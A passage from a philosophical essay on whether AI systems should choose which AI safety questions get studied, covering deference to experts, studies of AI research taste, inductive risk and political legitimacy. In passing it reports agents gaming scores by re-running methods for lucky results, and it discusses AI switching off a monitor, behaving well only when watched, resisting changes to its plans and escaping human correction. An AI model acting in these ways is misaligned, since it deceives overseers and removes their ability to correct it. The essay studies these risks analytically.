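The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out herself. On Zagzebski's view, the other person's belief should then replace her own reasons on the question. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with autonomy, because the person uses her own reflection to identify whom to trust.

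Replacing one's own judgment with a better judge's might be better than adding the two together. Suppose an AI adviser correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions about which research projects will succeed, a researcher correctly answers 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the adviser will be right on 32 of those. If the researcher follows her own judgment whenever they disagree, she will get 60 right instead of the 80 she would get by deferring. Overriding the adviser only sometimes would help if she could pick out disagreements in which she was right more than half the time, but her confidence may not identify them.

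Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that this leaves people defenceless against a bad expert. In one of her examples, a religious leader whose followers have good reason to trust him tells them something monstrous. If his word has replaced all their reasons on the subject, they have no grounds for rejecting it. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose word may count heavily but is still weighed with all the other evidence.

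A defender of replacement can say that the followers set aside their reasons only when answering the question, and may still use them to judge the leader. Raz illustrated a similar idea with a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the addition. That mistake may be tiny, while a total that is off by thousands may look plausible until someone checks the sum line by line. So people who defer can still catch clear mistakes, but they may miss larger ones that are harder to see.

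In safety research, the frightening mistakes are big ones that look plausible, such as the convincing but misleading safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. A researcher who had stopped weighing the reasons herself would struggle to catch them. Lackey's objection therefore seems strongest for high-stakes judgments with slow feedback. It is much weaker for choices such as which of ten training methods to try next, where a mistake becomes clear within hours.

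### Identifying an expert without being one

Deferring to a better judge makes sense only if people can tell who the better judge is. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between experts whose reasoning she can't assess, and discussed five kinds of evidence she could use. Safety researchers aren't novices, but they would become more like novices if AI systems surpassed them.

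A novice listening to experts argue may be unable to judge their premises, but she can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answers in return. Answering objections this way is weak evidence that an AI adviser is the better judge, because developers train language models partly on which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one.

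She can also count how many other experts agree, but Goldman warns that agreement adds nothing if the others just repeat what the first one says. Suppose an adviser is four times as likely to recommend a project if it is good as if it is bad, and that half of all projects are good. One recommendation then makes it 80% likely that the project is good. A recommendation from a second, independent adviser of the same quality raises this to 94%:

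odds with one adviser = 4 to 1 (80%)

odds with two independent advisers = 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 (94%)

If the second adviser is a copy that always gives the same answer as the first, the figure stays at 80%, no matter how many copies are added.

AI systems are often nearly copies of one another. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that Claude agents working on weak supervision soon concentrated on a few kinds of idea when they weren't assigned starting points. In a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents tried to reduce sycophancy in models, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique, which came from one earlier paper. The technique may have been the best one, and human researchers follow fashions too. But a laboratory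 that polled a hundred such agents would get far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. Models from different companies may be more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

Credentials can also help identify a better judge, as can the views of people who assess experts. Benchmark scores and outside audits serve the same purpose for AI systems, but they are only as reliable as the examiners. Claude models rated Claude's contribution for Anthropic's automation index, and METR had to rely on data that Anthropic supplied.

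Goldman's fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. An AI system isn't paid, but its developer makes money from it, and training can leave it with habits that distort its advice. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In about two-thirds of those cases, the agent had re-run the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. An adviser with that habit might favour projects that are likely to look successful.

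The remaining kind of evidence is an expert's track record. A novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still check an expert's prediction by looking at the sky that day. Goldman thought this might be the novice's best source of evidence, and it is the kind that researchers have begun to collect on AI.

### How good AI research judgment is

Anthropic compared Claude's small-scale research judgment with that of its own staff. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers and Claude were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better suggestion.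 The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64%.

This doesn't show that the newer model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The comparison used only moments where hindsight had shown the researcher's choice to be poor, so almost any other suggestion had an advantage. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports in a footnote that at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

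Anthropic doesn't report how common each kind of moment is, but the figures imply a break-even point. Suppose that a share *d* of all moments are detours, that the newer model wins 64% of those, and that it wins 20% of the rest. It then wins more than half of all comparisons only if

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) > 0.5,

which requires *d* to be above about 68%. Experienced researchers presumably don't go astray at two moments out of three. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models faced the same moments. Even so, with 129 moments, chance could shift either figure by about eight percentage points, and all the verdicts came from a Claude model judging other Claude models.

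Choosing the next step in an investigation is also very different from choosing what to investigate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of what to investigate. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model passes if it picks the proposal that this researcher preferred.

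Other researchers' scores matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. That estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time. After accounting for sampling error, Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance, and the other models did no better than chance.

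Part of the gap arises because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Such a specific fault may be fairly easy to fix, so it would be unwise to count on the gap lasting.

The human figure of 77% also needs careful reading, because it describes pairs that the benchmark's designers had selected for being clear-cut. Baig and colleagues report that before the discussions, and without any selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal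 valuable. On an ordinary pair, replacing one researcher with another would change the choice nearly half the time, which makes it harder to say what a laboratory would lose by replacing a researcher with a model.

AI systems do far better when people give them a score to raise. In the weak-supervision project, the agents recovered 97% of the gap and two people recovered 23%. But that comparison measures search more than judgment, because the two people only tuned four existing methods, while the nine agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. When the researchers tried the agents' best method on other kinds of task, it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding.

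Besides choosing the problem and the scoring, people in that project gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each piece of training data received. Agents without these suggestions made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the only meaningful human role in such work would disappear once AI could propose research directions effectively.

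Chen and colleagues tested human direction more thoroughly in August. Their agents tried to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, out of small models, while 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Each winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score.

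In the same study, 30 runs then started from a human researcher's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Human suggestions had helped in April but no longer did, perhaps because the agents ran on a newer model, or because they began with a literature survey that other agents had compiled. But Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since both groups read the same published research. People had also chosen the faults, the benchmarks and the scoring. Agents of this kind have nothing to work towards when a danger is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

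In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for calls to the model, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

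Judging by their logs, the agents seem to have directed the work badly. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and didn't use the criticism to start again, although recognising a dead end is a large part of research taste.

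Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and people who have spent months on a question may be attached to their own way of answering it. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model. METR's more recent finding about the limits of autonomous AI work at Anthropic is consistent with this.

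On Raz's account, AI systems may therefore already have some authority over how to raise a given safety score, but the evidence doesn't yet support their having much authority over which scores are worth raising.

### Taste better than the judges'

A test like TASTE can't show that an AI system has better taste than the researchers who supplied the answers. Suppose the researchers prefer the better proposal in 80 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge would agree with them on those 80 pairs and score 80%. A model that copied all their preferences, mistakes included, would score 100%, and it would lose marks if it then corrected any of those mistakes.

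It's unlikely that Fable 5 scored only 60% because its judgment was better than the researchers'. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, models in the study changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points, though the order shouldn't affect a good judge. The models that did this more also tended to score lower. But if a future model gave consistent answers and still scored 60%, we couldn't tell from the benchmark whether its judgment was worse or better than the researchers'.

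A track record could show whether an AI system is a better judge than a laboratory's researchers. The laboratory might collect pairs of proposals that the researchers and the AI ranked differently, run both projects in each pair, and later ask people to judge which was more useful without telling them who had favoured which. Running both would also show the laboratory what it would have missed by choosing only one.

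The test would take a lot of work. If the AI system really made the better choice in 60% of disputes, a laboratory would need nearly 200 disputes, and so nearly 400 projects, for an 80% chance of distinguishing its skill from luck by the usual statistical standard. The human proposals on which Baig and colleagues modelled theirs were for four-month projects with one or two researchers. At that rate, 400 projects would take more than 130 years of researchers' time. AI agents could run the projects much faster, but the results would then partly reflect how well agents carry out open-ended projects, and the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests they don't do this very well.

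Even a good record would mostly reflect projects that produced results quickly, and it would reveal little about rare catastrophes. Companies also replace their models every few months, so by the time the record was long enough to be informative, it might describe a system that nobody used any more.

### Checking the work and checking its source

Using a track record means judging an adviser by its past work. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced the work. A physicist could check the equations in a string theory textbook to see whether it is accurate, while someone who knows no physics could ask who wrote it and how carefully.

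People judge one another's work by both the output and the process that produced it. A researcher who reads a colleague's result usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, and so doesn't check every line. Carlsmith observes that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, so people have to rely more on checking the output. But output is hardest to check in conceptual research, which probably includes choosing which questions to study, so there people have to rely on the process instead.

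People can examine the process by testing how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or by using tools that partly reveal how it works internally. If the system consistently chose good experiments when its choices could be verified, and inspection found no sign of hidden aims, people would have some reason to trust its choice of questions. This inference fails if the system behaves well only where it expects people to check, so Carlsmith regards detecting and preventing such deception as especially important.

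The August study by Chen and colleagues used both kinds of check. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. Monitors then compared the description with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts. These checks make it harder for an agent to invent a justification afterwards. But the main monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could share their blind spots.

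Checking AI outputs may also become less useful. Anthropic warns of an "alien science" in which AI systems produce findings that people can no longer verify.

### Deference that people can take back

People can defer to an AI system for as long as the evidence supports it and stop when it doesn't. This revocable deference spares them from weighing every decision themselves without requiring them to give up control for good. A ship's captain does something similar when she takes on a harbour pilot. She chooses which harbour to enter and keeps command of the ship while following the pilot's instructions through an unfamiliar channel.

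Revocable deference answers part of Lackey's objection, because people can still use their own reasons to judge the adviser. It may also be a form of self-direction. Someone who knows the limits of her own judgment and chooses a better judge is still running her own affairs, much as Zagzebski argues about belief. If she most wants to prevent a catastrophe, insisting on making every choice herself could even work against that goal.

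But a formal right to take back control isn't enough. The captain has to notice that the pilot is steering towards rocks in time to change course. Carlsmith's arrangement, in which people step in when they find a problem, works only while they can find the problems and somebody could take over the job at short notice. Otherwise, the deference may become one of the handovers that nobody can reverse in practice.

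A laboratory could guard against this by letting an AI system choose some of its projects for a fixed period, while researchers continued to choose the rest. Disputed choices would add to the track record, and the researchers would stay in practice. When the period ended, the decisions would return to people unless they renewed the arrangement, so the AI system would have to keep earning its role. Somebody would need the power to renew the arrangement or let it lapse, and skill at choosing projects doesn't determine who should have that power.

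## Who is entitled to decide which safety questions are studied

A laboratory that lets an AI system choose projects for a trial period could leave the decision to renew the arrangement to its managers, a government or the people a mistake would endanger. Which of them should decide is a question of legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others.

Choosing what to research may not require any special entitlement. An entomologist doesn't need the public's permission to study beetles instead of wasps. Safety research is different only if the choice of question affects other people.

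### From a research question to a risk

Suppose a company can afford only one safety study before it releases a new chatbot. Its research director chooses to study whether the chatbot could escape human control rather than whether users could become emotionally dependent on it.

By the time the model is ready, the company has careful tests for escape and knows how earlier models scored on them, but it has only a folder of complaints about dependence. The managers who judge whether the model is safe enough to release have to rely on this evidence. The model passes its tests, they release it, and lonely users bear a risk that nobody has measured. If the director had chosen to study dependence, everyone would have borne a poorly understood risk of escape instead.

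The director may have chosen well, because an escaped AI could do far more harm. But her decision helped determine who would face which danger, and the users never learned that she had made it.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) examines a similarly indirect kind of power. People increasingly deal with one another through search engines, online markets and social media, whose designers shape what people can see and do without commanding anyone. Seth Lazar calls this algorithmic intermediary power. He thinks good ends aren't enough to justify it, because it also matters who holds the power and what procedure they follow in using it. A research director's power is more indirect still, because it shapes what decision-makers can know.

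The public could control model releases through a regulator and let anyone choose the research. This would help, and one could argue that the real power lies in the decision to release a model. But without a study of emotional dependence, the regulator would be guessing about it. If it refused to approve the chatbot until the company had done such a study, it would be setting part of the research agenda.

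The link between research and risk also varies. A theoretical paper that affects no release for twenty years exposes hardly anyone to risk, so its author is in much the same position as the entomologist. The case for a public right to decide is strongest for research that companies and governments use to judge whether a system is safe.

### How sure is sure enough

Choosing a research question involves deciding what risks people bear, and Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting a result does too. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered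 how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In AI safety, the two possible errors are releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one, which might have helped to treat diseases. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm of releasing it if it is, and *C* the cost of holding it back if it isn't. Holding it back has the lower expected cost if

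*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

Two people can agree on all the evidence and still make opposite decisions about releasing a model. Suppose both think the probability that it is dangerous is 5%. One thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, so she would hold the model back at any probability above 1%. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad, so he would release the model at any probability up to 10%.

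Jeffrey (1956) objected that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, since they can just report how probable each one is. This suggests an attractive division of labour for AI safety, in which researchers, human or artificial, report a 5% risk and a public body decides whether that is too high. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone can be fairly confident of rain without accepting any further hypothesis about her own confidence.

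Heather Douglas has a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She points out that researchers risk error long before they report a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret them. Her examples come from tests of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors. Public officials who receive the finished result usually don't see these choices, so they can't weigh them.

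A report that a model is 5% likely to be dangerous would have the same problem. Suppose an agent switched off a monitoring tool during a test and its logs don't show why. Researchers could classify this as a bug or as an attempt to avoid detection, and their decision would affect the 5% estimate before any public body saw it.

Choosing which problem to study involves values even more plainly. Rudner thought this too weak to support his thesis, because opponents could say that the choice comes before the science starts. Those opponents would still be granting that the choice involves values, and Douglas lists problem choice among the places where philosophers widely accept a role for values.

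A person doesn't necessarily have to choose which safety questions are studied. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that science is a problem of allocating limited time, attention and money, and that such choices "can't be delegated to machines" because they are social and depend on values. But people often delegate such choices, for instance when they give an executor instructions for dividing an estate. An AI directing research could ask people how bad they consider each error and apply their answers consistently. Tan also argues that a machine can't be held accountable, but this is a separate argument about who answers for a choice afterwards. He wrote the essay to introduce a website on which scientists select research ideas, so he has some interest in concluding that scientists will keep selecting them.

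Whoever directs the research still needs some weighting of the harms, though, and knowledge of the facts alone can't supply it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

David Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that experts' knowledge doesn't entitle them to rule, even if they know best. He calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about surgery than their patients do, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, and most of the people a badly tested AI system would endanger haven't consented to its release.

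Since hardly any government could claim everyone's actual consent, Estlund relies on what people could reasonably accept:

1. Political power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept.
2. Some reasonable points of view reject the claim that a given expert knows best.
3. So the expert's superior knowledge can't justify giving the expert power, even if the expert really does know best.

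Estlund counts a point of view as unreasonable if the person holding it is vicious or crazy, such as someone who believes that their race should rule the others. But a view can be reasonable and still be false. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, Estlund says, it wouldn't follow that Catholic doctrine could justify coercing atheists. He made the same point in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) about a proposal to give economists extra votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt the economists, and he thought that was enough to defeat the justification, whether or not he doubted them himself.

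Models have done poorly on tests of research taste, so anyone can reasonably doubt today that an AI system is the best judge of which safety questions matter. A long public record might eventually make it unreasonable to doubt a system's skill at picking experiments. It's harder to see how a record could do the same for its weighing of harms, because no run of successful projects would show how many cases of emotional dependence are as bad as a 1% chance of an AI escaping. Estlund's argument therefore seems likely to hold longest where the choice of research depends on values.

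Estlund cares about results, which might surprise instrumentalists like Arneson. If only fairness mattered, he says, a society could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal chance of influence because no one has any. His model is the jury. People have a duty to respect a verdict even when it is wrong, but only because trials have some tendency to reach the right one. He wants a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those that all reasonable people can accept, which may not be the most accurate one available. On this view, people could rightly turn down an AI director that would choose questions somewhat better, though Estlund gives no figure for how much accuracy they may give up.

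*Estlund on Epistocracy*, one of several critiques of the argument, says that the argument doesn't rule out every form of rule by experts, though the paper's own conclusion is still unfavorable to such rule. The options open to a society may depend on how it makes decisions, so the most expert decision-maker may not have the best options to choose from. In safety research, for instance, people might share records of their chatbot conversations for a study they had helped to choose but refuse to share them for one that an AI system had imposed.

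Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* poses a blunter challenge by arguing that citizens have a right that any political power over them be exercised competently. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote to competent citizens seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but he considers the restriction less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide. If he is right, researchers who kept control of safety research while knowing they were bad at it would wrong the people they endangered. But this right gives no reason to prefer Laboratory A to Laboratory P, because both choose equally well.

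Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without relying on Estlund's test of acceptability. On Viehoff's account, an expert's authority is supposed to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, and it fails if obeying leaves them with problems very like those the expert was meant to solve. Researchers who can't tell which safety questions matter may be equally unable to tell which AI system to trust about them. But this worry would fade as ways of checking AI judgment improved, so it supports human direction only while those checks are poor.

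### Equality and the question of who is on top

Thomas Christiano defends democracy on grounds of equality rather than reasonable acceptance. In *The Constitution of Equality*, he starts from the facts that people live in different conditions, disagree about justice, and are biased and fallible judges of one another's interests. Given these facts, he thinks each person has a fundamental interest in being able to see that society treats them as an equal. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he explains that a democratic assembly makes this equal treatment visible by giving everyone an equal say, and he takes this to be the sense in which democracy has intrinsic value.

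Christiano's principle requires that everyone's interests be given equal weight and that people can see this. An AI director might meet the first requirement, but if it were far more capable than people were, they might have to take this on trust. An equal say in the choice of questions would be visible even to someone who understood nothing about the research. That advantage would remain in the equal-results comparison, provided that people's ability to see themselves treated as equals doesn't count as a result. However, Laboratory P has this advantage only if the public has a say in what it studies, because outsiders can see that they have no say when a company's staff choose the questions.

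Niko Kolodny bases his version of the argument from equality on the idea that people have a claim against being anyone's inferior. The clearest case is slavery, which wrongs the slave however kindly the master behaves. But Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to one another in this sense. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he suggests that it is a category mistake to think of someone as inferior to Indonesia or to Procter & Gamble.

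If so, nobody could be the inferior of an AI system that had no standing in society. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw this conclusion for government. They note that Kolodny sees an advantage in living under laws that past generations made, because the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. They argue that automated systems have the same advantage. A police officer with discretion to search people stands above those she might search, whereas a machine applying a rule doesn't. By this reasoning, Laboratory A could be better than Laboratory P, because no person in A decides what risks others will face, as some people in P do.

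Sparks and Jayaram accept the objection that automated systems are just tools of the people behind them, but only in some cases. For example, a bank's lending program merely carries out the bankers' will if customers can't contest its decisions or influence its design. Sparks and Jayaram think automation avoids this problem when the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and those decisions depend only on factors that everyone can accept as relevant.

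An AI director inside a company looks much more like the bank's program. The company decides how to train it, what to tell it about company priorities and when to replace it. If managers can retrain it whenever they dislike its choices, they remain the superiors of everyone those choices endanger. Their power would also be harder to notice, because they could present a commercial decision as the system's impartial judgment.

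The managers could give up the power to retrain the system, but then the system itself might dominate people. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as one agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in another's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. Sparks and Jayaram say that today's automated systems can't dominate anyone because they have no will, but they exempt from this claim highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. A system that chose research, pursued it over months and resisted changes to its plans might well be exempt. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, goes further and applies Pettit's account to a superintelligent AI. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people if they had no effective way to contest its decisions.

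Kolodny and Pettit can therefore disagree about the same laboratory. If its AI system has a will but no social standing, Pettit's definition may count the system as dominating people, while on Kolodny's view nobody is subordinate to it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) compares the two ideas and notes that Kolodny doesn't tie subordination closely to freedom. The difference affects the remedy. Stopping the owners from using the system to rule others might be enough if the problem is subordination, but if it is domination, people also need control over the system itself.

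In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether Kolodny's theory explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. Without that explanation, an instrumentalist can try to debunk the dislike of having superiors in the same way as the feeling that Laboratory A lacks something. The kind slave master is a powerful example, but slavery differs from a research programme in so many ways that it isn't clear how much of the reaction carries over.

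Even if an AI that directs safety research is nobody's superior, people might still have lost the power to shape the terms of their shared life. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes this power from equality between people. If a society chose its safety research by lottery, nobody would be anyone's superior, but nobody would be directing the research either. Whether that matters depends on the value of collective autonomy, which needs a separate argument.

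### Free researchers or a public agenda

Anyone who thinks the public should have a say still has to explain how much. Scientists have traditionally defended their freedom to choose their own problems, and the classic defence is *The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Polanyi compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. The fastest way to finish it is to have many helpers work in sight of one another, so that each can respond when another fits a piece. A manager who directed them all would limit the group to what one person could work out. He argues that scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading one another's results and choosing problems that suit their abilities. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge the neighbouring fields. These overlapping judgments maintain common standards, so authority in science is "established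 between scientists, not above them".

He thought research could not be steered towards public benefit. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb provided one within months. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. He also described how British scientists drew up lists of neglected subjects for a government funding committee after the Second World War, with almost no effect. He thought this showed that central planning can't improve on scientists' own choices, but one half-hearted exercise is weak evidence for that.

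The argument also fits AI safety research poorly. Polanyi explicitly excluded work in industrial and government laboratories, where much of this research takes place, and he accepted that scientists may turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. Safety research is also meant to protect people, so it would fail if it only added to knowledge.

Polanyi also gives no reason to prefer human researchers as such. He wants each step to be taken by whoever is most competent to take it, and if that became an AI system, his reasoning would favour letting it do so. He opposes a single director. Hundreds of copies of one model would work like a central authority because they would tend to see the same possible next steps, just as the Claude agents converged on a few kinds of idea. Several independent AI systems working alongside human researchers would be much closer to his republic of science.

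The philosopher Philip Kitcher takes the opposite side in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He calls science well ordered when it pursues the questions that an ideal public discussion would choose. The participants would represent the range of views in society. After learning from experts what different lines of research might achieve, they would listen to one another's needs and revise their own preferences. Kitcher doesn't want a simple vote on research, because he expects uninformed voters to neglect questions whose importance they don't understand.

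Under his standard, the chatbot company's lonely users, their families and people worried about catastrophe would learn what each study could show before ranking escape and dependence as research topics. They might divide the money between the two. They might also choose escape, as the director did, in which case the company's agenda would have been well ordered even though nobody outside the company had helped set it.

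Kitcher's standard has a weakness for anyone who values taking part. The discussion it describes is an ideal, and research can match its outcome without the discussion happening. An AI system that could predict the outcome accurately might direct perfectly well-ordered research without consulting anyone. If people would still have a complaint, they must be entitled to an actual say. Christiano's reason for such an entitlement is that only an actual say lets people see that they count as equals. Otherwise, the ideal discussion is just a way of identifying good results.

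In practice, nobody could check such a prediction without holding something like the discussion, which is a good but instrumental reason to hold one.

### Nobody elected the companies

A few companies and funders now direct much of AI safety research, and the people affected did not elect them. The arguments from acceptability and equality therefore count against the present arrangement too. If it is fair to put Estlund's question to an AI system, it is also fair to put it to OpenAI's head of research. If lonely users have a right to a say in which harms a company studies, they don't have that say now.

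A defender of the companies could say that they spend their own money, under laws that elected governments made, and that their customers choose to use their products. This is a decent defence of the entomologist and of much commercial research, but it is weaker where a company's choices endanger people who never use its products. The same argument would apply equally to an AI director, since the company would be spending the same money under the same laws.

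Secrecy weakens the companies' claim to decide. Lazar argues that power can be legitimate only if competent members of the community can determine that those who hold it are using it properly, which requires explanations they can examine. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for its redactions to METR's report, but the public can't easily verify that. An AI director would also fail Lazar's requirement if nobody could follow its reasoning, but an AI system's full reasoning might be easier to publish than a company's.

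One illegitimate arrangement doesn't justify another, and someone can consistently object to both company staff and a company's AI choosing the questions. But that person can't then prefer Laboratory P to Laboratory A on grounds of legitimacy. At most, they can object that power is more concentrated in Laboratory A. Hundreds of researchers with different backgrounds can argue, resign or take a neglected question elsewhere, and putting a single model in charge of everything would remove even that informal check.

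Some decision-makers are legitimate without being elected, such as central bankers and, in most countries, judges. Rost points out that delegating power to unelected bodies works because a legislature or an electorate can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. Government safety institutes have at least a weak connection of this kind to voters, but a company's safety team has none unless a law gives the public some control over what it must study.

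Recent public campaigns have been about restricting AI development. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for international action to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. A petition can show that many people are worried, but its signatories are self-selected and can only support a text somebody else has written. Neither the petition nor the debate gave anyone a way to rank escape above dependence, or to move money between them. Tan's website does let users rate and comment on research ideas, including AI-generated ones, but it is for scientists, so it is closer to Polanyi's republic than to Kitcher's public discussion.

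A public exercise on safety priorities would need a representative group, time for its members to learn, and a budget bound by their decision. Sharp suggests that egalitarians should consider ways of reducing political hierarchy other than representative democracy, which Kolodny prefers. A panel chosen by lot might be one. Such a panel would probably choose worse than experts on technical matters, so it would make most sense to ask it how to weigh harms and leave the design of experiments to others.

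### A public vote for an AI director

Suppose a country holds such a discussion and then votes to let an AI system direct its publicly funded safety research for four years. The public can read the system's reasons, an elected committee can overrule it, and the arrangement ends unless voters renew it. In a neighbouring country, a company's staff direct their own research, as they do today. By the standards of Estlund and Christiano, the AI system seems to have a better claim to direct research than the company's staff.

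If that's right, legitimacy requires people to have the authority to decide who chooses the research and to change that decision, but not to choose the research themselves. A defender of human direction could, with some justification, call this human direction at the highest level, since voters decide when the arrangement stops. But the voters would have handed over nearly everything that researchers mean by directing research.

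Rost doubts that this kind of delegation could survive a very large gap in ability. He tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix the failures on scope and resilience, but he thinks the other two need new political theory, because people couldn't follow the authority's reasons or effectively contest its decisions.

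He also argues that the safeguards would fail together. With an ordinary agency, a court can catch what a legislature misses. But if nobody can understand the system's decisions, then courts, legislators and voters are all unable to oversee it. Voters could still have the legal right to end the arrangement, but they would not know whether they should.

Rost's analysis is conceptual and concerns an authority that can bind people and is far more capable than any human institution. A system that only recommends how to spend a research budget would have much less power, and today's systems are nowhere near that far ahead in choosing questions. Rost also admits that existing institutions don't meet all six requirements perfectly, although he treats failure on any one as enough to reject a proposal. A less demanding test might allow a modest AI to direct research. But the objection gets stronger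 as the system gets better, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hand over research because AI has become much better at it.

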